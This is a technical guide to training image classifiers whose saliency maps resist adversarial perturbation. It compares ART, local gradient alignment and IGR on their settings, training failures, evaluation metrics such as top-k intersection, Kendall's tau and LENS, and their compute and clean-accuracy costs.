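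One could also keep ReLU throughout, because the losses of Joo and colleagues can train a ReLU network, but a smooth activation is the safer starting point. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that ReLU can make training fail with a related penalty on the length of the classification loss's input gradient. With the same recipe, a ResNet-50 reached 60.34% clean accuracy with GeLU and 16.94% with ReLU. The ReLU network reached 59.46% under adversarial training, so the architecture alone does not explain the failure. This evidence is indirect, because their penalty acts on the gradient's length, while the cosine losses act on its direction.

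They also kept batch normalization in evaluation mode during these runs, with fixed rescaling constants, to isolate the effect of the activation. Another reason to consider evaluation mode is that, in training mode, one image's logits depend on the other images in the batch, so an input gradient computed for the whole batch includes their influence.

### Perturbation size and inner steps

For ART on CIFAR-10, the radius is $8/255$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, and the inner search takes three steps of $1.5/255$. Training code usually normalises the images by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the radius has to be divided by the same standard deviation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues include this division in their loss, with a standard deviation of 0.225. Without it, the perturbation would be less than a quarter of its intended size, and the error would not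 be obvious from the training curves.

For a pixel to move from one side of a ball of radius $\epsilon$ to the other in $n$ steps, each step must be at least $2\epsilon/n$. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use this value in their adversarial baseline, with three steps of $2.67/255$ in a ball of radius $4/255$. For ART on CIFAR-10, the minimum would be $5.33/255$, more than three times the step that Singh and colleagues chose. For their bird photographs, they cut the radius to $2/255$ but kept the step of $1.5/255$, so the search can cross the whole ball.

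In the CIFAR-10 sweep over the number of steps, clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attribution stability all levelled off after three steps. Crossing the ball takes 11 steps at $1.5/255$ per step, so the search still had room to move. The first few steps most likely find most of the misalignment that steps this small can find. The sweep did not vary the step size, so it doesn't show whether three larger steps would have trained a more stable network.

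In local gradient alignment, the radius instead sets how far away the random neighbour can lie. If it is too small, the neighbour never reaches a point where the feature ranking changes. In the four-input ReLU network, with a radius of 0.03, about 35% of random neighbours cross the border where features 2 and 3 swap ranks. The share falls to about 12% at 0.01 and to zero at 0.005. At 0.005 the loss would therefore be zero in every update, although an attacker with a slightly larger budget can reorder the features.

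### The weight of the attribution term

Singh and colleagues set ART's weight $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives up a little attribution stability for clean accuracy. In their sweep, attribution stability and accuracy under attack rose with $\lambda$ and levelled off after 0.75, while clean accuracy began to fall. They used the same $\beta$, $\lambda$ and number of steps in all their experiments but ran the sweeps only on CIFAR-10, so these values are a first guess for other data.

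A weight tuned for one loss is a poor guide to the weight for another, because the losses have different ranges. ART's loss starts near 0.69 and can only fall to 0.13. With $\lambda = 0.5$, perfect alignment would lower the total by 0.28, whereas the classification loss on ten classes starts at about 2.3. The alignment term therefore has little influence early in training and more as the classification loss falls. In Joo and colleagues' loss, the cosine term lies between 0 and 1, but the $\ell_2$ term has no upper limit and scales with the logits, so its weight needs a new search whenever the architecture or the input scaling changes. Joo and colleagues ran a grid search, training each setting three times from scratch, and list the need to tune several such values among their method's limitations.

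Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give the most detailed advice on getting through the first epochs. The length of the gradient changes drastically at the start, and they found it extremely important to use a low learning rate during warm-up ($10^{-5}$) and an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Without either, performance crashed even in smooth networks. They also raised the weight of the penalty linearly from zero over the first five epochs. ART trains using stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.1, so an adaptive optimiser is not essential for every loss of this kind. A cosine-based loss has a limited range, which may make it easier to train with than a penalty on length.

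### Two ways to save time

Joo and colleagues' loss averages over random perturbations, and they estimate this average from one random neighbour per image in each update. The estimate is noisy, but each image gets a new neighbour every epoch, and the noise averages out over many updates.

They also save computation by treating the gradient at the clean image as a constant. The update then pulls the neighbour's gradient towards the clean image's gradient but ignores how the weights affect that gradient. This made training about 25% faster, with no significant difference in accuracy or attribution stability.

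A short calculation suggests why the omission is harmless. Let $a = g(x)$ and $b = g(x+\delta)$. The derivative of the $\ell_2$ distance with respect to the weights $\theta$ is

$$u\cdot\left(\frac{\partial b}{\partial\theta} - \frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}\right),\qquad u = \frac{b-a}{\lVert b-a\rVert_2},$$

and the shortcut drops the second term. Since $a$ does not depend on $\delta$, the average of that term over random neighbours is the average of $u$ times $\partial a/\partial\theta$. In a smooth network, $b - a$ is about $H\delta$ for a small $\delta$. The noise is equally likely to be $\delta$ or $-\delta$, which give opposite values of $u$, so the average of $u$ is about zero. The dropped term therefore adds up to almost nothing over many updates. To first order, the same holds for the cosine.

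The argument for the shortcut requires symmetric noise. IGR finds the neighbour by attacking the classification, which biases the perturbation toward one direction, so the dropped term may not cancel. Anyone using the shortcut with IGR should test it first.

### Defaults in the released code

According to its README, the code that Joo and colleagues released uses ReLU by default, not the paper's softplus with $\beta = 3$. If a user selects softplus without giving a $\beta$, the code sets it to 20, which cuts the share of units near the bump from a half to 8% (see the table above). The other defaults are Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 128 images and changes to the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The README lists the noise radius, the two loss weights and the constant-gradient shortcut as options without stating default values, so it is best to set all four explicitly.

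Singh and colleagues published their code and link to it from their project page. The training schedule is worth checking there, because the paper describes a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10 but puts the last learning-rate reduction at epoch 150. The paper lists the same reductions for a 200-epoch run on SVHN, so the CIFAR-10 schedule may have been copied from those settings.

### What to record each epoch

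The total loss hides most failures. The following quantities reveal them, measured on a fixed set of held-out images with the same noise each time:

- clean accuracy, and the classification and attribution losses separately, before weighting;
- the cosine similarity between the attributions at each image and its perturbed copy;
- the length of the input gradient at both points, with its spread over the images;
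- the distance between the two gradients divided by the length of the gradient;
- for ART, the cosine of the image with the correct class's gradient and with the wrong class's gradient, separately;
- for losses with an inner search, the value of the loss before and after the search;
- a few saliency maps drawn with their signs.

An ordinary run with the attribution weight set to zero should log the same quantities, because several of them change during normal training.

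### Gradients that shrink instead of turning

If the $\ell_2$ loss falls but the cosine between the two gradients does not rise, the network is shrinking its gradients without aligning them. The ratio of the distance between the gradients to their length then stays flat.

Shorter gradients are not by themselves a sign of failure, since training for robust predictions also shortens them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the gradient and Hessian of the classification loss on 3,200 ImageNet images. Their penalty reduced the average gradient length from 28.7 to 0.31 and the Hessian norm from about $10^6$ to 0.79. The average ratio of Hessian norm to gradient length fell from about $10^4$ to 2.15, whereas scaling both down equally would have left it unchanged.

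Measuring only at clean images can make a network look better than it is. At clean images, the ratio was almost the same for the penalised network (2.15) and an adversarially trained one (2.17). However, the penalised network curved much more sharply than the other a small step along the direction of an attack, and it was also less accurate under attack.

### A cosine loss that never moves

In high dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. The typical cosine with a random direction is about 0.02 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.003 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. If alignment stays at this level, training has not begun to align the gradients. In the failed edge-alignment run of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, alignment was still 0.00 after 27 epochs. Their successful run took 128 epochs, compared with 100 for their penalty on gradient length.

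If ART's loss is stuck at 0.69, either neither gradient aligns with the image or both align equally well, and the two cosines must be checked separately to distinguish these cases. For local gradient alignment, a cosine loss near zero in the first epochs does not show that training is working, because an untrained network may barely distinguish neighbouring images.

The inner search is also worth checking. If someone computes ART's alignment loss with ReLU by mistake, the search still moves the pixels, because the image itself appears in the loss. But within a linear region the search treats both gradients as fixed, so it only turns the image away from the correct class's gradient and towards the wrong class's. When this happens, the loss rises during the search while the gradients hardly change direction.

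A network can also learn to resist a weak inner search without resisting stronger ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an ImageNet network against a single-step attack, and its robustness collapsed after epoch 43. By epoch 57 it still classified 52% of images correctly under the single-step attack, but only 9.78% under a 100-step attack. Anyone who cuts ART's three steps to one should also log the results of a longer attack.

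### Instability and falling accuracy

Without the $\ell_2$ term, gradient norms can drift, and their spread across images widens before the loss becomes erratic.

If the cosine term has too much weight, training runs smoothly and the similarity score is excellent, but the maps show edges whatever the input. A low insertion score reveals this problem, and plotting signed maps reveals the sign-flipping shortcut from the edge experiment.

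The usual trade-off of a higher attribution weight is that clean accuracy settles at a lower level. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised their penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4, accuracy under attack rose by 0.9 points and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. A sharp drop in the first epochs instead points to a problem with the activation, the optimiser or the learning rate, and lowering the attribution weight may hide the fault without fixing it.

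## Testing whether the trained ranking holds

Training logs don't show whether an attacker can still change the feature rankings in the trained network's saliency maps. Testing this requires a separate attack, and published attacks differ so much that the same training method can look excellent in one paper and mediocre in another.

### The same method in two papers

The table gives results from Singh and colleagues (middle column) and from Wang and Kong (right column). Both groups trained networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked the networks' IG maps with the top-$k$ version of IFIA, within a radius of $8/255$. Each cell gives top-$k$ intersection in per cent and $\tau$.

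| Training on CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, $k = 100$, 50 steps | ResNet-18, $k = 1000$, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.25 / 0.492 | 46.71 / 0.166 |
| Adversarial | 69.00 / 0.723 | 72.21 / 0.558 |
| ART | 92.90 / 0.918 | 70.44 / 0.688 |

Every $\tau$ is 0.17 to 0.33 lower in the right column. ART's lead over adversarial training shrinks from 0.20 to 0.13 in $\tau$, and its 24-point lead in top-$k$ intersection becomes a 2-point deficit.

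The two studies differ in the network, in $k$ and in the number of attack steps. Neither changed one setting at a time, so the effect of each is unknown. Under Wang and Kong's attack, ART scores 0.688, practically the same as the 0.694 they report for TRADES with IGR. Comparing that 0.694 with ART's 0.918 from the other study would make ART look far better.

Baselines with the same name can also be very different networks. Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.32% of clean test images correctly, while Wang and Kong's classified only 73.09%. Wang and Kong used a smaller architecture, ResNet-18, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, since the same architecture reached 81.33% with TRADES. Their baseline was probably weak and therefore a poor guide to adversarial training in general.

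Wang and Kong found that ART did worse than adversarial training on MNIST, with a top-100 intersection of 30.38% against 34.35% and a $\tau$ of 0.144 against 0.185. Ordinary training also had a slightly higher intersection than ART, at 32.21%. Singh and colleagues had tuned ART only on CIFAR-10 and did not test it on MNIST. Wang and Kong ran ART themselves but do not report the loss weight or the softplus $\beta$, so ART may be weak on black backgrounds or their settings may have been unsuitable.

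### How much overlap chance produces

Two random sets of $k$ features out of $d$ share a fraction $k/d$ of their members on average. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the chance level is about 3% for $k = 100$ and about 33% for $k = 1000$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the chance level is about 13% for $k = 100$.

A simple correction is to subtract the chance level $c$ and rescale:

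$$\frac{\text{overlap} - c}{1 - c}.$$

Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 then scores 38% in Singh and colleagues' study and 21% in Wang and Kong's, although its raw overlap was higher in Wang and Kong's. Adversarial training scores 68% in the first study and 59% in the second, and ART scores 93% and 56%. On MNIST, Wang and Kong's networks score 22% with ordinary training, 25% with adversarial training and 20% with ART. Their best network, trained using TRADES with IGR, scores 50%.

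The chance level also depends on whether the colour channels are merged into one score per pixel. Merging them would reduce a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 values to 1,024, which would triple the chance level for $k = 100$ to about 10%. With $k = 1000$, any two sets would then share at least 976 pixels, so overlaps such as 46.71% would be impossible. Wang and Kong must therefore have ranked all 3,072 values.

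An attack can push the overlap below chance because it lowers the scores of the features that ranked highest. Chen, Wu and colleagues show a flower photograph on which an ordinarily trained network kept only one of its top 1,000 features. If they ranked all 49,152 input values, two random sets of 1,000 would share about 20. The $\tau$ for this image was still 0.26, because in about 96% of all pairs both features lie outside the top 1,000.

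The attacker's choice of $k$ also affects $\tau$. Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 map moves the top 100 features to the bottom without otherwise changing the order. The top-100 intersection is 0, but $\tau$ is 0.87 because only 6% of the pairs have changed order. Doing the same to the top 1,000 features lowers $\tau$ to 0.12. In real attacks the other features move too, but the larger $k$ probably explains part of the drop in $\tau$ between the two studies.

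Tied scores distort $\tau$ on MNIST. About 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels have IG scores of exactly zero. Under Wang and Kong's printed formula, tied pairs contribute nothing, so even two identical maps would score only about 0.35. Their best network scores 0.454, so they probably used the common variant that adjusts the denominator for ties. With that variant, identical maps score 1, but if an attack gives every black pixel a different score, $\tau$ cannot exceed about 0.60. A $\tau$ of 0.45 is therefore closer to the maximum on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

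The scale used for Kendall's correlation can also vary. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes it as the proportion of feature pairs that two maps rank in the same order. Without ties, this equals $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.558 would become 0.779. The formula beside that description counts only the pairs whose first-listed feature ranks higher in both maps, so two identical maps would usually score about 0.5.

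Averages also hide differences between images. Singh and colleagues report means, while Sarkar and colleagues report medians, which can stay high even when a sizeable minority of images have very unstable maps.

### Attacking the finished network

A useful test attacks the attribution that people will look at. ART's $\tau$ on CIFAR-10, for instance, was 0.918 for IG but 0.703 for the plain gradient. The effect of training can even reverse from one attribution method to another. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on about 500 ImageNet images. They moved every pixel up or down at random by the full perturbation radius and measured the top-$k$ intersection as a percentage.

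| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 38.25 | 17.25 |
| Gradient times input | 33.16 | 17.14 |
| IG | 26.38 | 19.47 |
| GradSHAP | 22.90 | 17.14 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 10.27 | 23.74 |
| DeepLIFT | 29.07 | 55.72 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the overlap for DeepLIFT and cut it by more than half for the plain gradient. The advantage of adversarially trained networks therefore depends on the attribution method in this table, although Kamath and colleagues conclude that it disappears on large datasets.

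The attack should also target the quantity that the training loss protects. For a network trained with IGR, the attacker would maximise $1-\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))$, which has a usable derivative on a softplus copy of the network. Wang and Kong test the maps only with the top-$k$ attack. If the cosine drops sharply under the direct attack, the network is stable only at the neighbours it saw during training. The tester should also measure $\tau$ and top-$k$ intersection on the same perturbed images, because a high score on the trained quantity alone is weak evidence of stability. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) makes a similar point about GreedyAS, an explanation method that would be expected to rank first on the robustness score it optimises.

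A targeted attack is a useful addition because the top-$k$ attack is not always the worst case for $\tau$. When Singh and colleagues pushed ART's IG maps towards those of other images, $\tau$ fell to 0.648, compared with 0.918 under the top-$k$ attack. They do not state the radius of the targeted attack, so a larger perturbation may explain some of the difference.

IFIA finishes its search before filtering out images whose label has changed, so it may lose most of its strongest images when a network's predictions are fragile. The network can then look more stable than it is. Adding a term to the objective that keeps the prediction fixed avoids the problem, and Dombrowski and colleagues did something similar in their targeted attacks.

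Each attack starts from a random point or follows a path that can get stuck, so repeated runs give different results. Wang and Kong attack each image five times and report the mean, but an attacker would keep the best of the five. If the five scores for an image follow a normal distribution, the lowest lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. The gap is therefore wider for networks whose scores vary more, and switching from the mean to the worst run can change which network comes out ahead. (Repeated training runs are a different matter, because there the tester wants to know the typical result and its spread.)

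The attack should be run with more steps until the score stops falling. With steps of $1/255$ and a radius of $8/255$, a pixel needs 16 steps to cross the ball, so the 50 steps that Singh and colleagues used allow about three crossings. The seven steps that Ivankay and colleagues used leave much less room to search. When Singh and colleagues raised the step count for attacks on the classification, accuracy barely moved, from about 37.5% at 40 steps to 37.42% at 100 and 37.18% at 500. They report no such check for the attack on the maps.

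More attack steps do not help if the network has gradient masking, meaning that it is still vulnerable but its gradients do not lead the attacker to its weak points. Two signs of masking are that an attack without gradients does better than one with them, and that perturbations made on another network do better than those made on the network itself. Singh and colleagues looked for both. ART kept 44.7% accuracy on 1,000 images under SPSA, which estimates a slope from the loss at random nearby points. It kept 72.72% under perturbations made on an adversarially trained network. Both attacks were weaker than PGD, so neither test found signs of masking in the predictions.

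That result doesn't carry over to the maps, where ReLU's missing second derivative is an extreme case of masking. The tester needs a softplus copy of the network, preferably with several values of $\beta$, since a poor choice gives a weak attack. SPSA would avoid the second derivative because it only has to compute the map at each point. However, an SPSA attack on IG with 100 steps, 128 maps per step and 50 points per map takes 640,000 backward passes per image, so SPSA is realistic only for a small sample or for plain gradients.

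Another check, which takes less compute, is to increase the attack radius. Singh and colleagues tested radii of 2, 4, 8 and $12/255$, and ART stayed ahead of adversarial training at all four. If the score levels off well above chance at radii that visibly damage the image, the attack has probably failed.

Even a strong attack cannot prove that no worse perturbation exists. An upper bound limits how much any allowed perturbation can change the map. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) derives such a bound from a constrained optimisation problem. The true worst case lies between the change that the best attack achieves and the bound. If the two are far apart, the attack is weak, the bound is loose, or both.

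### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

A test should report results under both random noise and an attack, because they test different things. Kamath and colleagues added random noise at the full radius to images and compared the IG maps of ordinarily trained networks before and after. They used the same architectures as Chen, Wu and colleagues, who attacked their networks with IFIA, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable.

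On MNIST, noise lowered the top-100 intersection to 75% and the attack lowered it to 47%, so noise alone caused almost half as much loss as the attack. On the flower photographs, 82% of the top 1,000 features remained after noise and only 8% after the attack, so noise caused about a fifth as much loss. Kamath and colleagues argue that existing measures make random noise look as strong as an attack. That is partly true on MNIST, where the radius is 0.3, but not on the flower photographs.

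Using a single noise pattern for all images lowered the MNIST intersection to 59%, a larger drop than with separate noise for each image, but it did less damage on the traffic signs and flowers, where about 93% remained. The results for one pattern may depend on the random draw, so a tester should average over several patterns.

Kamath and colleagues move every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, while Joo and colleagues draw each pixel's change uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The first perturbation is about 1.7 times as long in Euclidean norm, so scores under the two are not comparable even at the same $\epsilon$.

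### When the top pixels move by one position

Top-$k$ intersection counts a pixel as lost even if its importance moves to a neighboring pixel. For example, if a saliency map highlights a vertical line one pixel wide and a perturbation shifts the line one column to the right, the intersection is zero, even though a viewer would hardly notice the change.

Kamath and colleagues propose measures called LENS (for locality-sensitive) that allow for such shifts. Let $S$ be the top-$k$ pixels of the original map, $T$ those of the perturbed map, and $N_w(S)$ all pixels within a window of $(2w+1)\times(2w+1)$ around any pixel in $S$. Then

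$$w\text{-LENS-prec} = \frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k},\qquad w\text{-LENS-recall} = \frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k}.$$

Both measures equal the ordinary intersection at $w = 0$, and both are 100% for the shifted line at $w = 1$. For rank correlation, the method replaces each score with the average over its window and then computes $\tau$. Singh and colleagues applied the same kind of $3\times 3$ average before locating birds from their maps, so the correlation of averaged scores can be closer to what a user works with.

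The new measures give much higher scores. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ordinary networks under the top-$k$ attack had a top-100 intersection near 40% but a 1-LENS-prec above 90%. This suggests that the attack mostly moves importance to neighbouring pixels.

But the windows also raise the chance level. On MNIST, $3\times 3$ windows around 100 randomly scattered pixels cover about 71% of the image, so two unrelated maps with top pixels scattered this way would score about 71%. Correcting for chance reduces the rise from 40% to 90% to one from about 31% to 66%, which is still large. Real maps are less scattered, which lowers the chance level somewhat.

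Chance overlap is a bigger problem for the second proposal, top-$k$-div. It picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes its neighbours, picks the next highest, and so on, so that the chosen pixels spread over the whole object. For one flower photograph, Kamath and colleagues report that the top-1000 intersection rose from 0.14 to 0.95 with both diversity and $5\times 5$ windows. But windows of that size around 1,000 random pixels cover about 79% of a 128 by 128 image, and pixels that are kept apart cover more, so most of the increase could be due to chance.

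Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of maps from the flower dataset, and 70% of the answers agreed with LENS rather than with top-$k$ intersection. But they counted an answer for top-$k$ only if the participant preferred the original map. They counted it for LENS if the participant preferred the perturbed map or found the maps different but both related to the image, so the 70% figure is weak evidence that people see the maps as similar.

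Changing the attack to target 1-LENS-prec directly made it weaker, even by that measure. A search that optimises a measure should do at least as well on it as one that optimises something else, so the new search must have failed to find the strongest attacks. The LENS scores therefore come from attacks not designed to lower them, and the worst-case scores may be lower.

Under LENS, adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM still gave more stable IG maps than ordinary training on all four of the smaller datasets, so the dispute is mainly about how fragile the maps are in absolute terms. LENS's tolerance for shifts makes sense only for images, since neighbouring columns in a table have no special relation to each other.

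### Swaps among near-equal scores

$\tau$ counts every swap equally, and how much this matters depends on how the scores are spread. If 3,072 scores lie evenly between 0 and 1 and one map receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, many neighbours in the ranking swap places, but $\tau$ falls only to about 0.98. If 2,000 of the scores are so close to zero that noise alone decides their order, 42% of all pairs are ordered at random, and $\tau$ drops to about 0.58 even when all the other pairs keep their order.

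Adversarial training concentrates importance on fewer pixels, so it can leave more pixels with importance scores close to zero. A lower $\tau$ may then reflect changes in the order of these unimportant pixels, while the important ones keep their ranks.

One response is to ask how far down a ranking the order means anything. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, treat each feature's score as a distribution, which they estimate from repeated runs of the explanation method. They measure how well two features can be told apart by

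$$d(p,q) = 1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)},$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The k-stability of a map is the largest $k$ for which the features in the top $k$ are all separated by at least a chosen threshold.

The distance between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta$ is $(2\Phi(z)-1)/\Phi(z)$, where $z = \Delta/2\sigma$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0.55 when the means are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 when they are two apart. In the example of 3,072 evenly spread scores with $\sigma = 0.01$, the distance between neighbours is about 0.03, and two features must be about 61 places apart for their distance to reach 0.81.

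Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and DiCE (a counterfactual method) on four small tabular datasets, with 50 runs for each of 50 examples. Separation was generally weaker further down the ranking. In a synthetic test, they added features while keeping the importances within the same range, and k-stability fell as the scores crowded together. Images have far more features than these datasets, so the effect should be much stronger for them.

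Conti and colleagues' method does not transfer directly to saliency maps, because the input gradient and IG give the same scores every time. Repeated runs would therefore separate every pair of pixels that isn't exactly tied. A tester would have to create variation between runs by adding noise to the image, which measures sensitivity to the input instead of randomness in the explanation method. Neighbouring pixels would probably still be inseparable, so k-stability might be close to 1 for almost every image. Comparing groups of pixels, an extension they outline, looks more promising.

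### Stability of the values, and of empty maps

Other measures use the scores instead of their order. Max-sensitivity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists among its evaluation measures, is the largest change in an attribution when the input moves within a given radius. Swaps between near-equal scores barely affect it because the values hardly change. It has the same scaling problem as the $\ell_2$ loss, but a tester can fix this by first dividing each map by its $\ell_2$ norm.

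All these measures give a perfect score to a map that never changes, even if it has nothing to do with the network. Infidelity checks for this. It perturbs the input by a random $I$ and compares the change in output that the attribution $\phi$ predicts with the actual change:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes a second check, which randomises some of the network's weights and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it does not depend much on what the network has learned. This check is particularly relevant to IG and ART because part of their stability may come from the picture itself, and a map from a randomised network shows how large that part is.

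## What the losses cost in compute and clean accuracy

Training a network for stable saliency maps takes longer, and the finished network usually misclassifies more unperturbed test images. Neither Singh's group nor Wang and Kong report training times, so the best way to estimate the compute their methods need is to count the gradients in each algorithm.

### Gradients per update

One unit of compute is the forward and backward pass that ordinary training runs on an image in each update. Computing an input gradient also takes one unit. If the loss contains an input gradient, the update must also backpropagate through the calculation of that gradient. The table is based on the assumption that this takes one more unit, so an input gradient in the loss counts as two.

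| Training | Plain input gradients | Input gradients differentiated again | Rough total in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Local gradient alignment | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Adversarial, 10 steps | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| ART, 3 steps | 0 | 8 | 17 |
| IGR with 10-step adversarial training | 10 | $2m$ | $11 + 4m$ |

ART computes eight gradients, one for each of two classes at each of its three inner steps and again in the final loss. Local gradient alignment treats the clean gradient as a constant and differentiates only the neighbour's. IGR compares two IG maps, each computed from $m$ gradients.

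By these counts, ten-step adversarial training takes almost three times as much computation as alignment, while ART takes more than the adversarial training it competes with. The counts don't measure running time.

IGR's total depends almost entirely on $m$, for which Wang and Kong give no value. At $m = 20$, the low end of the range Sundararajan and colleagues gave for IG, the total is 91 units. At $m = 1$ it is 15, but the map is then just the gradient at the image multiplied by the image.

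Wang and Kong describe IGR's compute use as similar to that of earlier methods. IGR uses much less compute than AdvAAT, which needs a new IG map at every step of its inner search. With ten steps, AdvAAT differentiates $12m$ gradients per update, compared with $2m$ for IGR.

IGR can also run out of memory, because the cosine depends on both complete maps and a simple implementation stores all $2m$ gradient calculations until the end. The training code can avoid this by first computing both maps without storing those calculations, then finding the derivative of the cosine with respect to each map. It then recomputes the $2m$ gradients one at a time, multiplies each by the derivative for its map, differentiates the result with respect to the weights and discards the calculation. This gives the same update for about 50% more work on the IG term.

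### Measured time and memory

Joo and colleagues measured time and memory relative to ordinary training. Each table cell gives time, then memory. In ATEX (Adversarial Training on EXplanations), a network learns from an earlier copy of itself. ATEX has three steps, and the table covers only the third.

| Training | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
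| Local gradient alignment | 2.75 / 2.64 | 4.10 / 2.65 | 4.94 / 2.19 |
| Hessian penalty | 4.25 / 4.36 | 8.95 / 6.62 | 13.88 / 4.06 |
| ATEX, third step | 2.25 / 2.81 | 2.22 / 3.16 | not measured |
| ART | 31.0 / 6.55 | 26.45 / 6.74 | not measured |

Alignment takes 3 to 5 times as long as ordinary training, close to its count of 4. ART takes 26 to 31 times as long, well above its count of 17. Second derivatives probably take more compute than the count assumes, but that can't explain the whole gap. On LeNet, the training times work out to 3.75 units for each gradient that training differentiates again for ART, but only 0.75 for alignment. Differences in the code or in the number of inner steps may account for the rest.

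ART's memory use grows much less than its training time because training can discard each inner step's calculation before starting the next, so memory only has to hold the largest single step. Even so, Singh and colleagues trained ART on bird photographs with batches of 90 images instead of the 128 they used for ordinary training, probably to save memory.

The Hessian penalty slows training more on larger networks and images. Mehrpanah and colleagues' estimate of a fourfold slowdown fits only the LeNet result. On ImageNet-100, training with the alignment loss takes about a third as long as training with the Hessian penalty.

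The table has no row for adversarial training, so the claim that alignment takes less compute than ten-step adversarial training compares a measured time for alignment with a count for adversarial training. The gap is wide enough that the claim is probably correct. It would not hold for single-step adversarial training, which takes about two units.

### The cost of tuning

Joo and colleagues timed ART on ResNet-18 but left it out of their stability tests on that network because it needed too much compute. A single training run is clearly possible, since Singh and colleagues trained ART for 100 epochs on a much larger network. The obstacle is the search for good settings, which takes many runs.

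Suppose a trainer tries four values for each loss weight and trains every setting three times. Alignment has two weights, so it needs 48 runs, which take as long as 197 ordinary runs on ResNet-18. ART has one weight and needs 12 runs, which take as long as 317. The full search therefore takes 1.6 times as long for ART as for alignment, whereas a single run takes more than six times as long. If ART's published settings work on new data, a single ART run takes far less time than tuning alignment from scratch.

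Another option is to smooth the map afterwards without changing the network. Joo and colleagues report that SmoothGrad maps resist attack because it averages over a much larger region than the attacker can reach. Smoothing does not affect clean accuracy, but every map requires computing many gradients.

With 50 noisy copies per image, SmoothGrad needs 49 more gradients per map than a plain gradient map does. Training a ResNet-18 with a gradient-alignment loss for 100 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images adds compute equal to about 15.5 million gradients. SmoothGrad therefore uses less extra compute for anyone who draws fewer than about 316,000 maps. However, a SmoothGrad map shows the network's average gradient around the image, not its gradient at the image itself.

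### Clean accuracy in every study

The table gives clean accuracy in per cent. The adversarial baseline is standard adversarial training for ART and the same adversarial loss without the IGR term for IGR. A dash means the study has no such baseline. The last three rows come from a 2026 study that smooths feature maps during adversarial training.

| Study | Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Ordinary baseline | Adversarial baseline |
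|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | ART | 89.84 | 95.26 | 87.32 |
| | | ART, least likely class as negative | 89.94 | 95.26 | 87.32 |
| | | Cosine distance to image, no negative | 89.21 | 95.26 | 87.32 |
| | | Euclidean distance to image | 91.66 | 95.26 | 87.32 |
| | | Penalty on the change in the gradient | 91.34 | 95.26 | 87.32 |
| | | ART, search also raises classification loss | 85.33 | 95.26 | 87.32 |
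| | SVHN, WideResNet-40-2 | ART | 95.47 | 95.66 | 92.84 |
| | GTSRB, WideResNet-28-10 | ART | 98.47 | 99.43 | 98.36 |
| | Flower, WideResNet-28-10 | ART | 93.21 | 93.91 | 92.64 |
| | CUB birds, ResNet-50 | ART | 77.51 | 81.12 | 70.30 |
| | CUB birds, VGG | ART | 74.51 | 72.94 | – |
| Joo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, LeNet | ART | 86.3 | 86.8 | – |
| | | ATEX | 88.0 | 86.8 | – |
| | | Hessian penalty | 86.3 | 86.8 | – |
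| | | $\ell_2$ only | 86.4 | 86.8 | – |
| | | Local gradient alignment | 86.1 | 86.8 | – |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Hessian penalty | 93.3 | 94.0 | – |
| | | $\ell_2$ only | 93.3 | 94.0 | – |
| | | Local gradient alignment | 93.0 | 94.0 | – |
| | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | Hessian penalty | 78.9 | 79.0 | – |
| | | $\ell_2$ only | 78.0 | 79.0 | – |
| | | Local gradient alignment | 78.0 | 79.0 | – |
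| Wang and Kong | MNIST, small network | Adversarial + IGR | 99.51 | – | 99.43 |
| | | TRADES + IGR | 99.40 | – | 99.40 |
| | | MART + IGR | 99.51 | – | 99.39 |
| | Fashion-MNIST, small network | Adversarial + IGR | 80.98 | – | 89.75 |
| | | TRADES + IGR | 80.61 | – | 78.82 |
| | | MART + IGR | 81.51 | – | 79.43 |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial + IGR | 73.69 | – | 73.09 |
| | | TRADES + IGR | 81.65 | – | 81.33 |
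| | | MART + IGR | 79.27 | – | 78.97 |
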